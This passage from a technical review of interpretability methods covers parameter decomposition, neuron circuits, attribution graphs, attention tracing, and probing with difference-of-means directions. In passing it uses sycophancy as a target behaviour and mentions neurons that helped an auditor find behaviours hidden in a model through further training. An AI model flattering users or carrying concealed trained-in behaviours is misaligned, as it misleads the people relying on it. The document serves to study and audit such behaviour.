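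Parameter decomposition is especially useful for attention because one component can span several heads. In the model's second layer, one head attends mainly to the previous token, and other heads do so to a lesser extent. VPD found one component in the query weights and one in the key weights that interact most strongly over short distances. Removing their interaction from the attention scores destroyed attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had shown it. A researcher who treated each head as a unit would have found several partial previous-token heads instead of one mechanism spread across them.

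The decomposition is still far from exact. When the researchers kept every component with an importance above zero and removed the rest, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level they estimate the model had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition also broke down under stronger attacks. Searching for the most damaging masks with 20 steps of optimisation produced a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model, but 160 steps produced a divergence of 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness may not be desirable, but at a divergence of 25 the predictions have almost nothing in common with the original model's.

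### Parameter decomposition beyond four layers

VPD judges components in every layer by their effect on the model's final output, which becomes a weaker guide as models get deeper. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, instead check the output of each matrix directly. In their method, ASPD, a sparse autoencoder learns features from the activations, and each feature also serves as the on–off switch for one weight component. The objective combines two reconstruction errors:

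loss = ‖Wx − Σ (v_c · x) u_c‖² + λ ‖r − r̂‖²

The sum covers only the active components. The second term is the autoencoder's error on an activation r from the residual stream.

GPT-2 small is the largest model that either team decomposed in full. Cao and colleagues split all 72 of its attention and MLP matrices into 442,368 components. They also decomposed one matrix each from Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B. On an intruder test where guessing scores 0.20, ASPD scored 0.62 on the Gemma matrix and 0.57 on the Qwen matrix, while VPD scored 0.20 and 0.22. VPD might do better with more careful tuning, but these results suggest that it doesn't readily transfer to larger models.

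ASPD gives better descriptions but a weaker test of what the components do. It drops VPD's requirement that the model still work when many different combinations of components are removed, because adding terms of this kind had mixed or negative effects on the researchers' measures. Without that requirement, nothing in the objective prevents a larger dictionary from splitting components, so ASPD probably shares this fault with autoencoders.

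Editing the weights gave mixed results too. The team removed the components with the strongest influence on a chosen feature in Qwen3 8B and measured the ratio of the change in that feature to the change in all the others. The ratio was 0.053, which was 6.7 times as high as when they removed random components, but most of the change was still in other features.

In GPT-2 small, ASPD recovered much of the known name-task circuit at a finer scale. Removing one query component and one key component from an S-inhibition head strongly suppressed the attention pattern that helps the model avoid the repeated name. Some components were less specific than the known mechanism. For example, a component in an induction head responded to the token after any name, whereas the circuit depends on the token after the repeated name.

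### Circuits made of neurons

Explaining a model through its neurons requires no second network and leaves no reconstruction error, but researchers largely abandoned neurons because so many seemed polysemantic. In November 2025, Arora and colleagues at the research lab Transluce and Stanford University reported that neurons had performed badly in circuit searches partly because of how researchers had used them. The team made two changes.

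They first switched from measuring the MLP layer's output to measuring its hidden units. Earlier studies had often used the output after it projects back down to the residual stream. That projection mixes all the neurons together, so a feature need not line up with any single output coordinate. Each hidden unit, however, passes through the nonlinear function separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons. Circuits made of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates.

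They also replaced integrated gradients with relevance patching, which treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed multipliers. For example, a common function in MLP layers multiplies its input z by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on z. At z = 2, this number is about 0.88 and the output is about 1.76. Relevance patching holds the 0.88 constant, so the slope is also 0.88 and multiplying it by the input gives the full output. It does the same for normalisation and the attention weights. Relevance patching takes one backward pass, while the team's version of integrated gradients took ten.

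They tested these changes on Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons at each token position. The task was subject–verb agreement, in which the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, and ablating them nearly destroyed the behaviour. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller.

That is strong evidence that a simple behaviour can depend on few neurons, but the test ablated only neurons, so all the attention heads kept working. The circuit also needed far more connections than neurons. When the researchers started from the top 1,000 neurons and removed the weakest connections between them, roughly 100,000 connections had to remain for faithfulness to exceed 80%.

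Holding the attention weights fixed also gives a score of zero to any neuron that acts only by changing where a head attends. In Anthropic's study of withheld answers, the refusal feature worked this way, so a search based on relevance patching might miss the neurons behind it.

The team also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the total logit they were tracing. They picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of a different state. Steering each group except "state" changed the model's top answer.

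Steering just one of the "say a capital" neurons made the model name the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions. So single neurons can have clear and consistent effects. But the 23 neurons are a selected sample, and the other 234 in the circuit may be harder to describe. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

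### The case against superposition

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) goes much further than Arora and colleagues and argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. Its author, Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, had helped to produce some of that evidence. In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, a feature for cars seemed to spread into several neurons that mostly responded to dogs. Cammarata and Chris Olah took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in an unrelated place, from which later neurons would recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers it from that combination, and knows of no second published example.

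The essay offers "recursive generalization" as the main alternative to superposition. On this account, a neuron starts with one function and gains related ones as it develops. One language-model neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Under superposition, the functions that share a neuron are an arbitrary set that happens not to interfere much, so a researcher who knows one can infer almost nothing about the others. If they arose by recursive generalization, a chain of small steps links them, and a researcher can study the neuron directly.

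Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular kinds of car, whereas superposition predicts that they would respond to several unrelated things.

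For language models, the evidence comes from Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3 32B, which treats a neuron's large positive and large negative activations as two separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

These figures count positive and negative poles separately, so a neuron with two unrelated jobs can still count as clean if one job uses positive activations and the other uses negative ones. The percentages also depend on how many weak activations the researcher includes and on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. It is also easy to invent a chain of associations after the fact, so it would help to know how often people find equally convincing links between jobs taken from two random neurons.

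The vision results are more persuasive, because changing the architecture made the neurons far easier to interpret. They show that superposition wasn't needed to explain why the neurons in one network had been hard to interpret. Superposition can still occur in other networks, since Elhage and colleagues produced it in a toy model.

### Describing neurons and counting them

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published by Goodfire on 10 November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a current mixture-of-experts language model. Each MLP layer in such a model contains many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For each token, the team ablated the least active 92.2% of neurons in the chosen experts, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Different neurons are active on different tokens, so this doesn't mean that the model could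 do without 92.2% of its neurons altogether.

A 2.9% rise may still be a substantial loss of ability. In the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a 0.4% rise corresponded to undoing about 18% of training, and a 4.8% rise to undoing about 73%. We can't apply those numbers directly to a much larger model, but they are a good reason not to treat 2.9% as negligible.

The team also tested the accuracy of short descriptions that AI agents wrote after experimenting on the neurons. Using only a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because even a vague description can rule out most random text.

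Two other tests were harder. In one, the judge predicted a neuron's activation token by token, and the researchers used these predictions in place of the ablated neuron's real activations. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage they considered recoverable. In the other, a model used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest. These results are good evidence that people can describe what neurons do when they are strongly active, which is also when they affect the output most.

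A group posting as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, then measured how many neurons other models need. It tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and for each one found the smallest share of neurons that kept the rise in loss within 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, this fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed on each token still rose about twentyfold. The four families of ordinary, non-expert models all showed an increase:

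| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The group also questions how sparse Goodfire's model really is. Besides the experts that the router chooses, the model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues kept all its neurons. Counting them raises the share kept from 7.8% to about 18%. If researchers instead rank all the active neurons together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss.

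In a mixture-of-experts model, neurons may look selective partly because the router sends them only certain kinds of tokens. In two other models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends less on token identity. Where routing makes neurons look more selective, a full description of a neuron has to include which tokens the router sends to its expert.

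These results show that a larger model uses more neurons on each token, at least under this rule. They don't contradict the finding that most neurons are describable, because inneratom-ai didn't test descriptions, which it plans to do next.

The 286,000 neurons in Gemma 3 27B preserve the model's predictions in general, so they don't show how many neurons a single behaviour needs. The 200 neurons in Llama preserve only a preference between two verb forms. They were also selected differently. Inneratom-ai kept the neurons with the strongest activations, some of which may hardly affect the output, while Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by their estimated effect. Neither number is a good guide to how many neurons sycophancy needs, because sycophancy affects many words in a reply but leaves much of the model's general knowledge unused.

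### Facts spread over many readable neurons

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what neurons add to the model's output as well as what activates them. An MLP neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, and only the size and sign of that multiple change from token to token.

This can make a seemingly polysemantic neuron much easier to understand. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John". An automated description based only on what activates the neuron didn't include the name.

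Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers.

Their work on facts shows most clearly that the two requirements are separate. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, so facts are distributed. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still interpret them. The model recalled facts through several paths at once, so ablating one interpretable neuron may have no effect. An entangled behaviour might similarly depend on many neurons that are each interpretable.

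Such a list can be useful before anyone has a full explanation. A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), selected neurons by what activated them and what they added to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model by further training.

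### What the sceptics object to

Cammarata's essay drew criticism before the technical results came out. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thought it gave the public an unrealistic impression of the field, and estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much.

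Tigges and colleagues have now published measurements, which weakens the objection that this is only a hunch. Potts's other point still holds, because none of the new results explains a complex behaviour from start to finish.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. A researcher could have a good description of nearly every neuron and still understand very little of how hundreds of thousands of them together produce a reply. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata accepts that some people have taken the claims too far and that we don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

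### Choosing a unit for an entangled behaviour

Neurons exist only in MLP layers, so they can't explain how attention moves information between tokens. An explanation of sycophancy would probably have to cover both MLP layers and attention. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, predicts in the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Thinking in Silico* that researchers will combine neurons for MLP layers, parameter decomposition for attention, and a learned representation for the residual stream. Goodfire develops several of these methods, so Balsam has an interest in the outcome, but the prediction fits the evidence so far.

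Starting with neurons makes sense for the MLP layers, because neurons require no extra training and leave nothing out. If the neurons are too numerous or too hard to describe, a researcher can then train an autoencoder and check whether its features give a shorter explanation without losing too much of the behaviour.

| | Learned features | Weight components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people describe them? | Often, with millions of features in large models; absorption creates hidden exceptions | Often in small models; ASPD also does well on single matrices from models of 2 and 8 billion parameters | Mostly, when strongly active; weak activations are less clear |
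| Does a behaviour need few of them? | Yes for simple tasks, but the number depends on dictionary size | About 205 per token in a four-layer model, before pruning for one behaviour | About 200 for subject–verb agreement; many for a typical fact; up to 286,000 per token to preserve general predictions |
| Main advantage | They can represent directions in the residual stream that match no single neuron | They can separate mechanisms that span several attention heads | They are part of the model, with no reconstruction error or dictionary size to choose |
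| Main weakness | Reconstruction error and splitting | Nobody has yet shown that they work across a whole large model | They don't cover attention, and circuits of them can be too large to read |

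## Tracing a computation through features

A list of active units doesn't show how one leads to another. Sparse feature circuits were an early attempt to connect learned features. Their nodes are sparse autoencoder features, and researchers use gradients to estimate how much each feature affects the output, much as they do for attention heads. But an MLP layer often lies between two features, and its nonlinearity makes these estimates unreliable.

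Transcoders avoid this problem by replacing the MLP layer. In March 2025, Anthropic used them to build attribution graphs. An attribution graph shows which features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

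### Replacing the MLP layers

An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP layer. Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. With x_ℓ for the residual stream at layer ℓ:

features at layer ℓ: a_ℓ = g(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

imitated MLP output at layer ℓ: ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a_1 + D_{2→ℓ} a_2 + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

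The rows of E_ℓ are the directions that the features read, and the columns of D_{k→ℓ} are the vectors that layer k's features write to layer ℓ. The function g sets values below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared error between imitated and real outputs, summed over layers, plus a penalty for feature activity.

Cross-layer transcoders, which write to later layers, make the graphs shorter. On a prompt asking for Copenhagen's country, transcoders that each wrote to only one layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version put them all in the first layer, and the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps instead of 3.7. The shorter graph is easier to read. But in the longer one, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other across layers, and if the original model does this too, the shorter graph misrepresents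 the model.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on each token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. Errors build up when a transcoder replaces every MLP layer at once. In a smaller, 18-layer research model, the version with replaced layers had the same top next-token prediction as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts where the original model predicted the correct token with a probability below 80%.

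The researchers therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add an error term equal to whatever the transcoder missed. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the original model. The corrected model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly, but the error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

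### Computing an edge

With attention and normalisation frozen and the MLP layers replaced, everything between two features is linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

edge = a_s × Σ_ℓ d_{s,ℓ} · (J_ℓ e_t)

Here a_s is the source's activation, d_{s,ℓ} is the vector it writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the direction the target reads. The matrix J_ℓ describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry information from the source to the target. The sum runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target.

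In a hypothetical example with a two-dimensional residual stream, a source with activation 3 writes (0.5, 0) at layer 5 and (0.5, 1) at layer 6 per unit of activation. The target, at layer 7 and the same token, reads the direction (0.4, 0.2). If nothing changes the vectors on the way, the dot products are 0.2 and 0.4, so the edge weight is 3 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 1.8. If the source were at an earlier token and its only route were a head that copies vectors unchanged and gives that token half of its attention, the edge weight would be 0.9.

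A target's incoming edges add up to its total input. Suppose the first target receives 1.8 from the source, −0.5 from another feature, 0.3 from a token embedding and 0.4 from an error term. Its total input is 2.0. If its threshold is 1, the target is active, but without the source it would receive only 0.2 and stay inactive.

### Pruning, grouping and testing

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues convert each edge into a share of its target's input, ignoring signs. The source above accounts for 1.8 of 3.0, or 60%. If the target accounts for 20% of the input to the answer's logit, the path through both has a strength of 60% of 20%, or 12%. A node's influence is the sum of the strengths of all its paths to the output, and they discard the nodes and edges with little influence.

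Pruning usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes while reducing the explained behaviour by 20%. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features in the graph, rather than from error terms or nodes that pruning removed. On one prompt about an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes scored 0.87, while the default pruning setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70.

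Researchers then group related features by hand into "supernodes". For an acronym that takes its D from "Digital", one team grouped three features that respond to the word in different cases and contexts, because only its first letter mattered. No automatic method they tried could produce every grouping they needed, so the diagrams in the published case studies depend partly on the researchers' judgement.

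The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by changing features in that model, usually by pushing their activations below zero. They apply the change over a range of layers and let only the layers after that range respond. Direct effects within the range automatically agree with the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in the model's output.

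Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs more broadly. The influence of one feature on another in a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. Predictions about the whole activation were reasonably accurate one layer after an intervention but much worse many layers later, so a short step in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain of steps.

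### Two-step recall, rhymes and addition

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised an association between the two cities, or it could first identify the state. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues tested this by suppressing groups of features, and by replacing the Texas group with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland:

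| Intervention | Completion |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress "Dallas" | Capitals of other states |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Words that aren't capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Sacramento |

The swap is the best evidence for an intermediate step, because general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce the correct capital. But the graph also has edges directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

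In the poetry case, which concerns a longer span of text, the model received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began. The researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the last word.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". The features also influenced earlier words in the line, such as the "like" that introduced the comparison with a rabbit. Suppressing the features for both words and adding one for "green" changed the ending only when the researchers intervened at the line break.

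The team then added features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. This shows that such features can control how a line ends. However, the team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined, either because the model sometimes doesn't plan or because the transcoder lacked the right features.

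For 36 + 59, the graph shows two main paths in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which promotes answers ending in 5. Together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98, which is roughly the right size but has a different last digit. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, which doesn't match the graph.

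The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic problems. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995, because the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's first volume ends in 9. Replacing this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. So a learned feature can have one clear meaning and still serve many behaviours, which makes it hard to assign to any one of them.

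### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though this share is hard to measure precisely. They chose the published cases because the method had worked on them, and they say that even those explanations cover a small fraction of what the model does. They think that failing to find a problem in a safety audit would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe, because the method could easily miss it.

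Outside researchers could soon try the method themselves. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for open models, with an interactive interface on the website Neuronpedia. By August, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs there. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents another library, which trains cross-layer transcoders and builds graphs, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a 4-billion-parameter model that also takes images. The method is now much easier to apply, but several of its limits are especially serious for entangled behaviours.

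### Frozen attention

In the invented example, an edge of 0.9 depended on a head giving half of its attention to the source. The graph includes the edge but doesn't show why the head attended there, so it is nearly useless when a behaviour depends mainly on where the model attends. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", not how induction led the model to attend to it. A graph of a sycophantic reply might trace the answer to the user's opinion without showing why the model attended to the opinion and not to the evidence.

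Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added an explanation of attention. They split a head's attention score, before softmax, into contributions from pairs of features:

score = Σ_i Σ_j q_i k_j (u_i · W v_j) + bias and error terms

Feature i has activation q_i and direction u_i at the position that attends, and feature j has activation k_j and direction v_j at the position it may attend to. The matrix W combines the head's query and key matrices. The pair adds q_i k_j (u_iᵀ W v_j) to the attention score, so if the activations are 2 and 3 and the match in brackets is 0.5, it adds 3. The team also calculated how much each head contributed to each edge. To keep this manageable, they used sparse autoencoders at every layer instead of transcoders, so effects through the MLP layers were no longer linear.

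On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, heads attended to "Sally" partly because a feature there marked it as the name of an aunt or uncle. When the team removed this feature from the keys of selected heads, the model suggested generic aunt names instead. They had to remove it from 3% to 10% of all heads to get this result, but from fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the other heads. The researchers suspect that self-repair explains the difference.

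The method also revealed a mechanism the researchers hadn't expected. When the model was asked whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two matched, and others did so if they clashed. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model recalled the banana's colour and compared it with the one in the question. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23. Anthropic's later study of withheld answers used the same kind of query–key analysis.

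A word's attention score only partly explains how much a head attends to it, because softmax weighs that score against the scores of the other words. A head may attend to one word mainly because something lowered the scores of the others, and researchers have to look for such effects by hand.

Other groups have replaced the attention layers too. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a sparse substitute called Lorsa. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* combines Lorsa with transcoders on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 and shows which pairs of features drive attention. Many of Lorsa's parameters were never active, although *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that a better starting point for training sharply reduced this problem. In *Decomposing Query-Key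 Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead look for small, readable subspaces in which a head's queries and keys match.

These tools don't always produce a simple account of an attention head. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) examines a head that seemed to attend to items that don't belong with the rest. In 98% of 185 test sentences listing five cities, one of them foreign, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the others. The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text. In one case, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a", because an earlier head had stored information about Zambia there. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.08.

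### Error terms

An error term affects later features but has no inputs of its own, so tracing stops when it reaches one. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the team couldn't tell what triggered the refusal. A transcoder is likely to do worst on unusual prompts like this one, which matter a great deal for safety.

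In August 2025, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, with researchers from five organisations, published a review of the method. It reports that error terms often block the important circuits. One attempted remedy was to train the transcoders further so that the whole replacement model would match the original's predictions. In GPT-2, this reduced the KL divergence between the two from 0.33 to 0.20. But the replacement score, which measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced back to the input through features, fell from 0.723 to 0.705, so matching a model's output more closely does not guarantee a better explanation. Adding a direct linear connection to each transcoder also improved its reconstruction but did not generally improve the graphs.

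Anthropic has also tried replacing transcoders with sparse mixtures of linear transforms.

### One prompt at a time

An attribution graph shows how a model added 36 and 59, but not how it adds in general. Feature splitting makes it difficult to generalize by comparing graphs from many prompts and keeping the features they share. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all of them. Twelve examples of flattery would probably have even less in common, and a long reply needs a separate graph for each word.

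Another option is to calculate the connections between features from the weights, without any prompt. Most of these connections are hard to interpret, because features that are never active together can still have large weights between them. Keeping only the features that were active on addition problems made the results much clearer. That works for a narrow task with a known set of prompts, but sycophancy has no such set.

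More recent work tries to reduce the manual labour. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label and group features, and reports useful annotations on 15 reference graphs from one model. It groups features without using their layers, positions or connections to one another, all of which human researchers use. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* tests whether groups of features stay stable across related prompts. Its author has medium confidence in the method for short factual prompts and low confidence that it extends to long reasoning.

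*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) makes the graph smaller. It trains features only on what changed between a base model and a version trained for reasoning, and treats the base model's computation as a background through which those features interact. This could help explain a behaviour that later training introduced, but it would not explain any part of the behaviour that the base model already had.

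### Features that stay off

A standard graph contains only active features, but a behaviour sometimes depends on a feature being off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when it responds to a user, and features for familiar names suppress them. If the model wrongly treats a name as familiar, it may make up an answer. The graph of that answer won't include the "can't answer" features, because they are off.

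Lindsey and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan with questions about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and including features that were active on either prompt. This method requires the researcher to guess the right comparison. A model might flatter someone because a feature that usually leads to criticism is inactive, and the graph would give the researcher no reason to look for that feature.

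Ameisen and colleagues suggest ablating active features to see which inactive ones switch on. Kamath and colleagues' attributions show when an active pair of features reduces attention to a position, but they don't solve the broader problem of finding the relevant features among millions of inactive ones.

### Counting characters on a curve

Sometimes the features are right but give a needlessly complicated explanation. The joint review warns that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. For example, other researchers found that models represent numbers on a helix and add them by something like rotation, whereas attribution graphs show a collection of features for particular combinations of digits. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* found interesting structure with cross-layer transcoders, but also signs that they may divide a mechanism differently from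 the original model.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, the most detailed study of this problem, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026; first published online in October 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of a fixed width. Suppose a line has room for 50 characters and already contains 42. The word "tin" fits, but "aluminum." with the space before it needs ten characters, so the model should start a new line. To do this, it has to track character counts, even though it receives only tokens.

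The team first tried probing and patching without features and made little progress, because they didn't know which quantities to look for. They then used an attribution graph to find features for the position in the line, the line's width and the characters remaining. Ten features represented the position. Each was active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters, and the ranges overlapped.

This suggested a continuous quantity. The researchers averaged the residual stream for every count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation. Within them, the counts lay in order along a twisting curve, and the ten features marked points along it. A linear probe, which fits the count to a straight line, had explained 98.5% of the variance in the count. A researcher who saw only that result could easily have concluded that the model stores the count along one direction.

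A curve is useful because a head can rotate it. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a count of i characters is a point on a circle at an angle of 3i degrees, and a line width of k is a point at 3k degrees. Rotating the count by 15 degrees makes the match between them

cos(3(i + 5 − k)°)

The match is greatest when five characters remain, whatever the line's width. In a 50-character line, it is 1 after 45 characters and about 0.26 after 20. If the model stored the character count and the line width along a single direction, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing without marking the end of the line.

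The team found heads that work very similarly. In the residual stream, the directions for a count and a width had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one head's query and key matrices transformed them, the similarity was close to 1 for widths slightly larger than the count. The head therefore attends to the previous line break as the end of the line approaches. Several heads use different offsets, because one head alone can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. A researcher who described one of these heads with ten count features and, say, ten width features would have to read up to 100 interactions. The geometric description needs only one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work a "complexity tax".

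Further along, the model represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary would rank a random position with a line break above a random position without one 91% of the time.

The interventions support this account. Ablating the six dimensions mainly harmed the prediction of line breaks, and replacing their values with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. Some counting heads also attend to "@@", which marks sections in records of code changes. Inserting it into ordinary text diverted those heads' attention and disrupted the line break. Most of 180 other two-character insertions had only moderate effects.

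Counting is also spread across many heads. Five heads in the first layer gave a rough estimate, and eleven heads across the first two layers gave a better one. Each first-layer head contributes something close to a straight line, and only their sum forms the curve, so no single head contains the count. This is encouraging for entangled behaviours because a computation spread across many components can still have a simple description. But the researchers already knew which quantity to vary and could generate as many examples as they liked. They don't have a method that finds such curves automatically, and they relied on ordinary features for the parts of the task that involve meaning. Nobody knows whether flattery has an equally simple geometry.

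Later work has tested how general the curve is. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* trained a small transformer on line breaks and found that the curve emerged just as predictions became accurate. Ablating the curve's dimensions had no effect early in training but did more damage as the curve formed. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* compared open models and found that size alone doesn't determine how well they break lines.

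Luger and colleagues returned to one of the heads that measure line width in Claude 3.5 Haiku. This head also connects the tokens within a multi-token word, and the two tokens of a year such as 1776. Its attention patterns and individual attributions suggested that it handled every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the team tested each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

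## Reading the model's state without tracing a full circuit

Attribution graphs often give no clear explanation, and each one covers only a single prompt. A researcher can often learn something with much less work by examining what the model represents at a given moment, without tracing how it got there. For example, when a chat model agrees with a user that 18 − 12 = 5, it would help to know whether its activations still represent 6 as the right answer. If they do, the model is probably deferring to the user; otherwise, the user's claim may have changed the answer the model computes.

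The methods differ in how much the researcher has to specify in advance. A probe reads one property the researcher has chosen from the activations, a lens ranks words from the model's vocabulary, and some trained models describe an activation in full sentences.

### Directions from a difference of means

Suppose a researcher has saved one layer's activations while a model wrote flattering replies, and again while it wrote plain ones. The simplest way to get a direction for flattery is to subtract one average from the other:

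v = mean activation on flattering replies − mean activation on plain replies

For a new activation h, the same vector can act as a probe or steer the model:

probe score = h · v

steered activation = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards flattery and a negative one pushes it away.

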